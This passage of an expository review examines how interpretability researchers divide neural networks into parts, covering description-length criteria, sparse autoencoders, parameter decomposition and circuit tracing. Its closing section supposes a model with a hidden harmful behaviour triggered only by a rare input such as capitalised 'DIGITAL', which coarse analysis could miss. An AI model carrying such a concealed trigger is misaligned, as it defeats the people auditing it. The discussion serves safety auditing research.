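- In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day, the activations at first seemed to fill much of the plane. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This left seven separate clusters.

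Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring consists of seven discrete states. The shift towards neighbouring days that Engels and colleagues had found was real but small, and the model didn't use it to represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that a model normally produces, and that part of the pattern comes from the scores for the names of the days. They also note that because there are only seven days, discrete states were more likely here than they would be for colours.

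The character count is a better candidate for a continuous feature. Simple classifiers trained to read it from the activations were typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap and leave no gaps like those between the days. But Gurnee and colleagues moved the model's estimate only to the average activations for actual counts, and didn't map how sensitivity varies along the curve. If sensitivity is fairly even, the count works as one continuous quantity in the model, but if there are ten regions of low sensitivity, each centred on a latent, the latents are the units.

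## Choosing the parts by the shortest description

If we can't tell whether the curve of character counts is one part or ten, we can use the minimum description length principle: out of all the accounts that fit the data well enough, we choose the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. For networks, this gives a rule for when to stop dividing. We should split a part only if the shorter descriptions this allows save more bits than it takes to describe the new parts. The rule doesn't refer to what a field takes as unproblematic or what an investigator wants to know, so it might meet Franklin-Hall's objection by giving a reason why some parts are better than others.

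### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to send a large set of activation vectors to someone else. We could send every number in every vector. Or we could send a dictionary of directions once and then, for each input, only the active entries and a correction for whatever error remains. The total length would be

total bits = L(dictionary) + Σ L(active entries) + Σ L(remaining error)

where L is the number of bits for each item and the sums run over all inputs. The dictionary is a one-off cost, while the other two terms grow with the amount of data.

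The lengths depend on the code, the scheme that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. A good code gives common things short messages. At best, an option with probability *p* takes an average of −log₂ *p* bits, so naming one of three equally likely options takes 1.58 bits and naming one of nine takes 3.17.

In the earlier example of objects with three colours and three shapes, the sparsity penalty favoured nine entries for the combinations over six for the separate properties. Every property has a strength of 1 and both dictionaries reconstruct exactly, so for each object we only have to send which entries are active. If colour and shape vary independently, and the code is designed for objects with exactly one of each, naming a colour and a shape from the six entries takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits. Naming one of the nine combinations takes the same number of bits. The six-entry dictionary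 gives the shorter description overall because it has three fewer directions to send. If each direction consists of six eight-bit numbers, that saves 144 bits in total.

Now suppose that blue things are nearly always square. The three colours are still equally common, and red and green objects still have each shape equally often, but 98% of blue objects are squares, 1% are triangles and 1% are circles. With six entries, describing an object now takes 3.03 bits on average. If we add a seventh entry for "blue square", which we can send without naming a shape, the average falls to 2.70 bits. The new direction takes 48 bits to send, so adding it shortens the total description once we have more than about 150 objects, leaving aside the bits needed to agree on the frequencies. Giving each of the nine combinations its own entry would save only another 0.004 bits per object, so the two further directions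 would shorten the total only after about 25,000 objects. The best number of parts is six, seven or nine, depending on how much data we have to send.

### Judging sparse autoencoders by length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to SAEs. They don't count bits for the remaining error. Instead, they choose a tolerance and compare only SAEs whose error stays within it. They also ignore the dictionary's own length, which matters little when there is enough data. An SAE with D latents, of which L0 are active, then needs at most about

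L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per activation vector, where B is the number of bits for each latent's strength. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent, so a larger dictionary has to reduce the number of active latents to be worthwhile.

For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and seven bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the seven bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by much less than their figure suggests. It also explains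 only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact, and the comparison adds no bits for the variance it misses.

In their main experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different widths and sparsities on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the SAEs to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training images. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are a sensible choice of parts, and sparsity alone would have favoured the memorised digits. But the experiment used only one small dataset and one error tolerance, so we don't know whether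 strokes would still give the shortest description at a stricter tolerance.

A combined latent is worth having when it shortens the description. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs, and the code sends each latent separately as on or off. If the features are independent, latents for A and B take 0.938 bits per input. Replacing them with three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", takes 0.954 bits, although it lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19. If the correlation between A and B is 0.5, the three latents take only 0.837 bits. The three-latent description becomes shorter once the correlation passes about 0.16. Training an SAE for sparsity alone favors splitting in all these cases, so minimizing description length prevents some splitting but not all of it.

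This code gives a different answer for the coloured shapes. Even when colour and shape are independent, the nine combinations now win:

| Code | Bits with six entries | Bits with nine entries |
|---|---|---|
| Name one colour and one shape, or one combination | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Send on or off for every entry | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Number every entry and send the numbers of the active ones | 5.17 | 3.17 |

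The second code is wasteful because, once we have said that an object is blue, we still have to say that it isn't red or green. The third wastes bits by allowing for pairs like "red and green". Both codes use extra bits to treat the properties as separate, and those bits carry no information about the objects.

A better code can also make an entry for "blue square" unnecessary. If we name the colour first and then use a different shape code for each colour, six entries take 2.70 bits per object even when blue things are nearly always square. Separate entries for all nine combinations can't take fewer bits, so we would never add a seventh entry.

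Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar point about general and specific features. An ordinary SAE trained for sparsity might learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals, because only one of them would be active at a time. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird, sending these two latents takes 0.90 bits per input. Sending whether there is an animal, and then whether it is a bird only if there is one, takes 0.88. The saving is small here, but they show that the second way is always shorter. Under this code, a general latent stays active on its special cases, so absorption no longer helps. They proposed SAEs with this tree-like structure but did not train any.

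### Splitting up the weights

An SAE gives a short description of a network's activations, the results of its computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for a short description of the weights that do the computing. They treat all the network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. The components have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. They measure a component's simplicity by its rank, the number of independent directions its weight matrices read from and write to, summed over all layers.

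One test used the small network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, and when only one feature is present, the network uses only that column. The obvious parts are therefore five matrices, each with one of the columns and zeros everywhere else. The method found them with almost exactly the right directions, but the columns were about 10% too short. Standard ways of factoring a matrix couldn't find these five parts, because they give at most as many parts as there are dimensions, here two.

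Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components won't keep splitting as SAE latents do. They consider a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, could always describe this layer with more and narrower latents. But parameter components have to add up to the matrix, so we can't just add more of them.

That requirement isn't enough. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and its inputs always lie along one of three directions spaced 120° apart. We can give each direction a piece that copies only the part of the input along that direction. Together, the three pieces return 1.5 times the input, so we add a fourth piece that subtracts half of it. The four pieces add up to the original layer. But on any input, the piece for that input's direction gives the right output by itself, so the network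 appears to need only one piece at a time. With more directions in the data, we could make more pieces in the same way.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) rules this out by testing the pieces that the network supposedly doesn't need on a given input. If the network really doesn't need them, we should be able to remove any combination of them, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The four pieces fail this test because the output is 1.5 times too large when we keep the three copying pieces and remove only the fourth.

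In practice, a small extra network estimates how much each piece matters on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between this estimate and 1, and adjusts the pieces until the output stays the same. A penalty pushes the estimates towards 0. To save memory, Bushnaq and colleagues start with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, and group them into larger components afterwards.

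They gave the method 20 subcomponents for the pentagon matrix, and it used five. They then added a layer to the network that passes on its two numbers unchanged, much as in the example above, and again allowed 20 subcomponents. The method used two, which add up to the layer. So in these small networks, allowing extra subcomponents did not lead to more splitting.

The number of parts can depend heavily on the method. In a harder case, the network computes 100 functions of the form *x* + ReLU(*x*) with only 50 neurons. Both methods divided the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the weights leading out, Braun and colleagues' method also found about 100 parts, while the newer method found 50 subcomponents. These form a single component of rank 50 because the network needs them together on most inputs.

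Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't know which answer to expect. They think the single component is right because their decomposition matches the network's computations more closely, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components could be active. But when they raised the penalty in their own method too far, the single component also split into roughly one part per function. The reconstruction error rose too, which is evidence against the split, but not decisive for someone who would accept a larger error to use fewer parts on each input.

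### From toy models to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a whole language model, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model, which the paper calls small, has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million were decomposed. The main change to the method is that, besides removing subcomponents at random, training searches for the removals that do the most damage. The decomposition allowed 38,912 subcomponents. The model used about 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 at each token.

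They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents allowed. The number in use, counted somewhat differently here, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, with about the same accuracy and sparsity. This is the clearest case in a language model of a decomposition that stops growing when more subcomponents are allowed. In contrast, when they enlarged transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, nearly all the new latents came into use.

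It is less clear that the decomposition stops at the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured what share of the parts in a small decomposition matched more than one part of a larger one, which would be a sign of splitting. It was 57% for one type of transcoder and 2.7% for their own method. But a part with no match also counts as unsplit, and their subcomponents generally matched poorly. When they compared each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run with a different random seed, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28, up from 0.01 before training. The individual reading and writing directions had a similarity of about 0.5, slightly higher than for transcoders trained on the same objective, but lower than the 0.61 to 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way.

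As with the unstable SAE latents, separate runs may find the same subspace but divide it differently. For example, the layer that passes on two numbers can be split into two rank-one pieces along any two perpendicular directions. If this were the whole explanation, grouping the subcomponents into larger components should make the runs agree. But grouping raised the average similarity only slightly, to 0.32, although Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't tuned the grouping carefully. They doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and suspect it may have a range of equally good ones.

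### What fixes the shortest description

Once we choose a code, a dataset and an error tolerance, the shortest description doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But we still need a basis for choosing those three things.

Bushnaq and colleagues face this most directly with the tolerance. Keeping only the subcomponents that the language model supposedly needs raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had after 12% of its training. When they search for damaging removals, the divergence between the outputs of the damaged model and the original (0 when they agree) is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

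They don't want a decomposition that could survive any search, though. Every unused part interferes slightly with the output, and a thorough enough search can add up these small effects until they matter. A completely robust description would have to include all those parts, so it would no longer be short. They suggest asking instead which removals we might realistically want to make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs, so the standard depends on what someone intends to do with the description. They would also like a future version to give short, rough descriptions or long, accurate ones from the same decomposition.

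The grouping of subcomponents raises the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups that minimise

cost = Σ *s*ᵢ(log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

where *k* is the number of groups, *s*ᵢ is how often the network needs group *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the group's rank. The first term is the cost of naming a group to someone who already has the full list. The second is the cost of sending the group's matrices to someone who wants only one input explained. The number α sets how much the second reader matters compared with the first. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two rank-one subcomponents are equally common and occur together half the time. The cost is lower if we merge them when α is below 6.6, and lower if we keep them apart when it is above. Bushnaq and colleagues chose α without testing many values, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses because the subcomponents were usually understandable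 on their own.

Even the measure of simplicity is open to dispute. Braun and colleagues point out that rank depends on how a network is arranged in layers, so a computation spread over several layers could count as more complicated than the same computation done in one. Bushnaq and colleagues add that we want a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for it. They know of no general measure of how simple a computation is.

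Using computer programs as descriptions, to avoid choosing a code, doesn't settle what the parts are. In any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that produce the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. A flexible program could learn which shapes go with which colours, so it would need the same number of bits per object with six dictionary entries as with nine. The description lengths for the two dictionaries would then differ by a fixed number of bits, and changing the programming language can reverse such a difference.

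The choice of data has a more natural answer, which is the data the network was trained on. But someone who studies how a model handles medical questions has little reason to describe the rest of its abilities. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrower set of data to save computation, which would recover only the parts that matter on that data. If blue triangles were common in the narrower set, the dictionary could stop including "blue square".

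An investigator's interests therefore still affect the result through the choice of settings, but experiments could measure how much. If the same parts gave the shortest description over a wide range of codes, tolerances and datasets, investigators with different purposes would get the same list. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents allowed and found a stable count. They did not report whether the parts stay the same as the tolerance changes, and their runs with different random seeds did not all produce the same parts, even with the same settings.

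## Letting the question decide how finely to divide

The shortest description of a network depends on the coding scheme, the error tolerance and the dataset, and investigators choose these according to what they want the description for. They could also choose the parts directly to suit that purpose, as neurobiologists do when they stop at ion channels. Interpretability researchers often do this already when they study a particular behaviour, although some of them assume a complete list of features in their longer-term plans.

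### Whether features are all there is

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, a network represents some of the things it computes with as directions, and in the strong version it represents all of them that way. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote the essay in a personal capacity, considers the weak version well supported because researchers have found many clear examples. But examples can't show that a network represents everything as directions. Researchers often don't say which version they mean. For instance, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that "intermediate layers of language models store features linearly".

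Much work on SAEs also assumes that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. This could be false even if a network used only directions. For example, computer programs often use a counter to track how many times a loop has run. The counter has a clear purpose, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so it would be hard to interpret by looking at inputs. A large enough catalogue of understandable features would describe the whole network only if both this assumption and the strong version were true.

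Smith's main argument against the catalogue comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If we explain how someone finds a legal chess move by saying that they have a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how they find a legal move on the mental board, which is nearly the same problem. To avoid an endless series of pictures, the explanation has to end in something that follows the rules without looking them up, which Dennett calls tacit representation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because a long search gave better results, there may be no single place in the program that contains the reason. Similarly, a latent for Arabic text shows how a network stores the fact that a text is in Arabic, but not whether the network identified the text by its alphabet or by something closer to grammar.

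In a later review of the essay, Smith judged this regress fatal to any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a human meaning, and said that the title should have been more confident. The argument seems to prove less than that. It shows that a catalogue of features is not a full explanation, but a correct catalogue could still exist. The explanation could end in the arithmetic that turns one set of features into the next, and those features could still form a fixed list. Smith considers one version more defensible, in which directions are the network's main internal format and may or may not mean anything to us, but remains sceptical of it.

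In the comments on Smith's essay, one reader doubted that current methods could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function in the network but didn't fit the picture of features as single directions, and gave the circles that Engels and colleagues found as an example. Supporters could broaden the word "feature" to include circles, but this would make the hypothesis vaguer and harder to test. Another reader suggested expecting single directions where a layer has to make a decision about a property, because one direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two outcomes. Properties that the network combines with others but doesn't decide about could occupy larger subspaces.

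### Rules, cases and memorised examples

Lawrence Chan, who helped explain the modular-addition networks, thinks researchers use the word "feature" for a range of units. At one end, the units are the true computational primitives, the variables that the network's algorithm uses. Further along, each unit stands for a group of inputs that the network treats alike. At the far end, each unit stands for one memorised input.

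Chan imagines a network that classifies images as showing a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Suppose that one layer represents colour and shape separately, and the next layer uses both to choose the answer. We could say that the network has two features, colour and shape, or four, one for each kind of object. If we had studied only twenty images, we could even list what the network does on each one. Increasingly large SAEs trained on this layer might have two units, then four, then twenty.

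The two-feature description best predicts how the network will behave in new situations. If a change in lighting disturbed the network's colour signal, this description would lead us to expect mistakes about both eggs and cubes, whereas the list of four kinds gives no reason to expect those mistakes to occur together. Unfortunately, Chan knows of no computational primitives that researchers have definitely identified outside small networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

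Chan used to argue that SAEs would be useless if they only sorted inputs into cases, but no longer thinks so. If a network processes objects similarly within each of the four kinds and differently between them, we can test its behaviour on four cases instead of every possible image. Programmers do the same when they test one value from each range that their code should handle alike. Memorised units can be useful too, because some of what a network learns is a list of separate facts. No rule gives celebrities' birth dates, so a description with one entry per person may be the right one even when we understand everything else about the network.

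Investigators can choose to sort inputs into cases, but this saves work only if the network treats the members of each case alike. They have to check the network to find out whether it does.

### Grouping latents for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described a method that Anthropic uses to explain how a language model responds to one prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from the residual stream at one layer and help predict the outputs of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. Their transcoders had between 300,000 and 30 million latents. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active latents affected one another and the model's answer.

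About a hundred latents were active at each token, so even a short prompt could produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues removed the parts that contributed least to the answer. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and reduced the share of the behaviour the graph explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections could still remain, so the team grouped the latents by hand into "supernodes".

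In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt had supplied the N. Three latents were active on the word "Digital", and they responded to different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, and all three latents had positive connections to the same later latents, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one part. If capitalisation had affected the answer, they would have had to keep the latents separate.

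They also changed the basis for grouping to suit the claim they were making. Sometimes they grouped latents that were active in similar contexts, and sometimes latents with similar effects on the output. They tried to group latents automatically by decoder directions or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. When they studied how the model produces the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, their Michael Jordan group even included a latent that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". This latent would look poor as a general part of the model, but on this prompt it did the same job as the others.

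Ameisen and colleagues then tested the groups by intervening on the original model. They set every latent in a group to the negative of its original activation and measured the effect on the other groups and the answer. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened a later group that prepares the model to write "DA", as their graph predicted. For the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the group for a final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the final 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the group for a final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. So although they had chosen the groups to suit their question, the test could still show that their explanation was incomplete.

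Grouping by hand is slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model instead. The model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and sorts them into named groups, then does the same with the rest in batches of 50. Finally, it merges equivalent groups, including those that are equivalent only for this prompt. A graph with about 585 latents costs around 60 cents. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the model's groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better on automated measures of interpretability. On two-step questions about capitals, the paper reports that the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

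These scores show that the groups make sense to a reader, but not that the network uses each group as a unit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) similarly points out that researchers often don't use interventions to check their labels for single latents. It proposes fixed rules that group latents by how they respond to a few prompts about a chosen concept.

### The best dictionary size depends on the task

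Researchers also choose a grain when they choose the size of an SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight tests. They compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that size helped on some tests and hurt on others:

| Test | What it measures | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations | Generally better |
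| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent is active | Generally better |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over part of a general latent's work | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted association | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka SAEs |

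In the last test, the researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example to recognise professions when every doctor in the data is a man. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier's bias falls. If one latent carried gender in a small dictionary and sixty narrower latents carried it in a large one, removing twenty latents would remove gender completely from the small dictionary but only partly from the large one. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500 latents, and the designs without nested groups still did worse at larger dictionary sizes. However, they gave every SAE the same amount of training data, and the larger ones might have benefited from more.

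The best sparsity depended on the task too. SAEs with few active latents were often easier for people to interpret. But SAEs needed more than 400 active latents, far above the usual range of 20 to 200, to do best at changing one fact about a city (such as its country) without changing others (such as its language). Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.

Some of these tests are less reliable than they seemed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran several of them five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. When the test for spurious correlations removed ten latents, the average score was 0.174, and a difference of less than 0.031 between two single runs could be due to the seed alone. When the test removed 500, scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On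 artificial data with known features, the test gave better scores to SAEs that had recovered the features less well when it removed large numbers of latents. Karvonen and colleagues averaged over many SAEs, which should reduce the noise but can't help if a test measures the wrong thing.

The evidence that large dictionaries do worse at removing bias is therefore weak. The evidence on absorption is stronger because Chanin and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, although Chanin did not audit the benchmark's version. Automated interpretability scores varied little between runs, but Chanin couldn't test them on the artificial data, which has no human concepts to describe.

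*Med-SegLens* (2026) compares SAEs for networks that outline structures in medical images. The SAEs had 8, 16 or 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. The smallest had broad latents that were hard to interpret, and in the largest, latents split and many were never active, so 16 times gave the best balance. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to guide the production of varied training data, and reports that results were not very sensitive to size between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a size that suits the task is reasonable, but for some tasks the choice may hardly matter.

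### What the purpose leaves open

Williams and colleagues defend this practice in general terms. They say that researchers who look for "the true, disentangled features" of a network assume that it has one natural decomposition, whatever we want to explain. When features split, these researchers conclude that something has gone wrong, but splitting may be a problem only under that assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and they expect different purposes to need different decompositions. They add that interpretability researchers sometimes take this view already without stating it.

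This seems right about some cases of splitting. A dictionary with one latent for "the" in mathematical prose and another with separate latents for "the" in algebra and in machine learning could both be useful, without either being a mistake. But differences in purpose can't explain the many different latents that Paulo and Belrose found in two SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, because no researcher's question depends on the initialization.

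Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so "as mechanisms, they are underdetermined", meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one set of features as the parts that produce the behaviour. The paper recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers should first say exactly what they want to explain, because this determines what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture, and then check the neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task information from the activity of many neurons after excluding the individually selective ones, so an explanation based only on the selective neurons would have been incomplete.

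Hu, Jiang and colleagues also separate several claims that researchers often confuse. A network may contain information without using it, and a part may affect behaviour without doing the job researchers assign to it. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain impaired the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so it gave a misleading picture of what the region did. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts partly compensate, so the head may look less important than it was.

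An intervention meant to identify a part's job should therefore test predictions that rival accounts don't share. If we put all the latents in the first half of the model into one group, suppressing it would certainly change the answer, and the group would pass mutual manipulability as easily as Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons do. But we couldn't use this group to predict which letter of the acronym would change. With the hand-made "Digital" group, we can predict that suppressing it will mainly affect the D. An interest in acronyms is a good reason to ignore capitalisation, but the "Digital" group belongs in the explanation only if such predictions succeed.

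Absorption shows how a part that everyone accepts can fail this test. Someone studying spelling could reasonably see no need to look inside a latent for words that start with S. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of such a latent that is active on 95% of these words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. If the researcher suppressed it, the model might still spell "short" correctly, because the latent for "short" also encodes the first letter. The mistake was assuming that one latent covered every S word. Spelling by first letter is still a sensible thing to explain, and the question was not too coarse. The researcher could fix the problem without a new dictionary by grouping the general latent and the "short" latent in one supernode, but would first have to find all the latents that cover the exceptions, each of which may be active on only one word.

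Hu, Jiang and colleagues' final principle is to revisit the choice of unit after testing it. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that subspaces are more stable between training runs than individual latents. A researcher who wanted an explanation that another laboratory could reproduce would have reason to treat the subspace as the unit, even if the latents inside it had clearer names.

### Looking for behaviour nobody has described

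Letting the question decide how finely to divide a network is hardest when the question is whether a model will ever do anything dangerous. We can use difference-making to decide which details to ignore only after we have named the effect we want to explain. Suppose a model has a harmful behaviour that nobody has seen and that appears only when "DIGITAL" is in capitals. An investigator who had merged the three "Digital" latents would have discarded the difference in capitalisation that triggers it.

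With a complete catalogue of a model's features, the investigator wouldn't have to guess which ones were relevant. Smith notes that *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed something like this, checking whether every feature is safe. But the plan works only if the strong linear representation hypothesis is true and people can understand the features. A dangerous tendency might also be tacit, with no feature representing it. Bacteria, for example, often act as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without needing to represent that goal anywhere. Even a catalogue of explicit features is far from complete. Anthropic researchers speculated that there may be orders of magnitude more features than their SAE with 34 million latents had found.

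Smith replies that it depends on whether we want examples or guarantees. An incomplete set of features can be very useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, because one clear case is enough. Guaranteeing that no such behaviour exists requires much more. This reply deals well with an incomplete catalogue, but it doesn't make a coarse description safe. An investigator can start with large groups and divide them wherever the predictions fail, as neurobiologists would look inside a channel if it behaved strangely. But if a behaviour has a rare trigger, the predictions may not fail during testing, and the investigator would have no reason to divide the group.

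An investigator can also get a guarantee by proving a limit on how much all the omitted details together could change the output, without knowing which details are irrelevant. Yip and colleagues treated the neurons as an approximate integral to do this for modular addition, but their bound was loose and the network was tiny. This looks harder for a language model, because Bushnaq and colleagues found that many small omissions can add up to a large change in the output.
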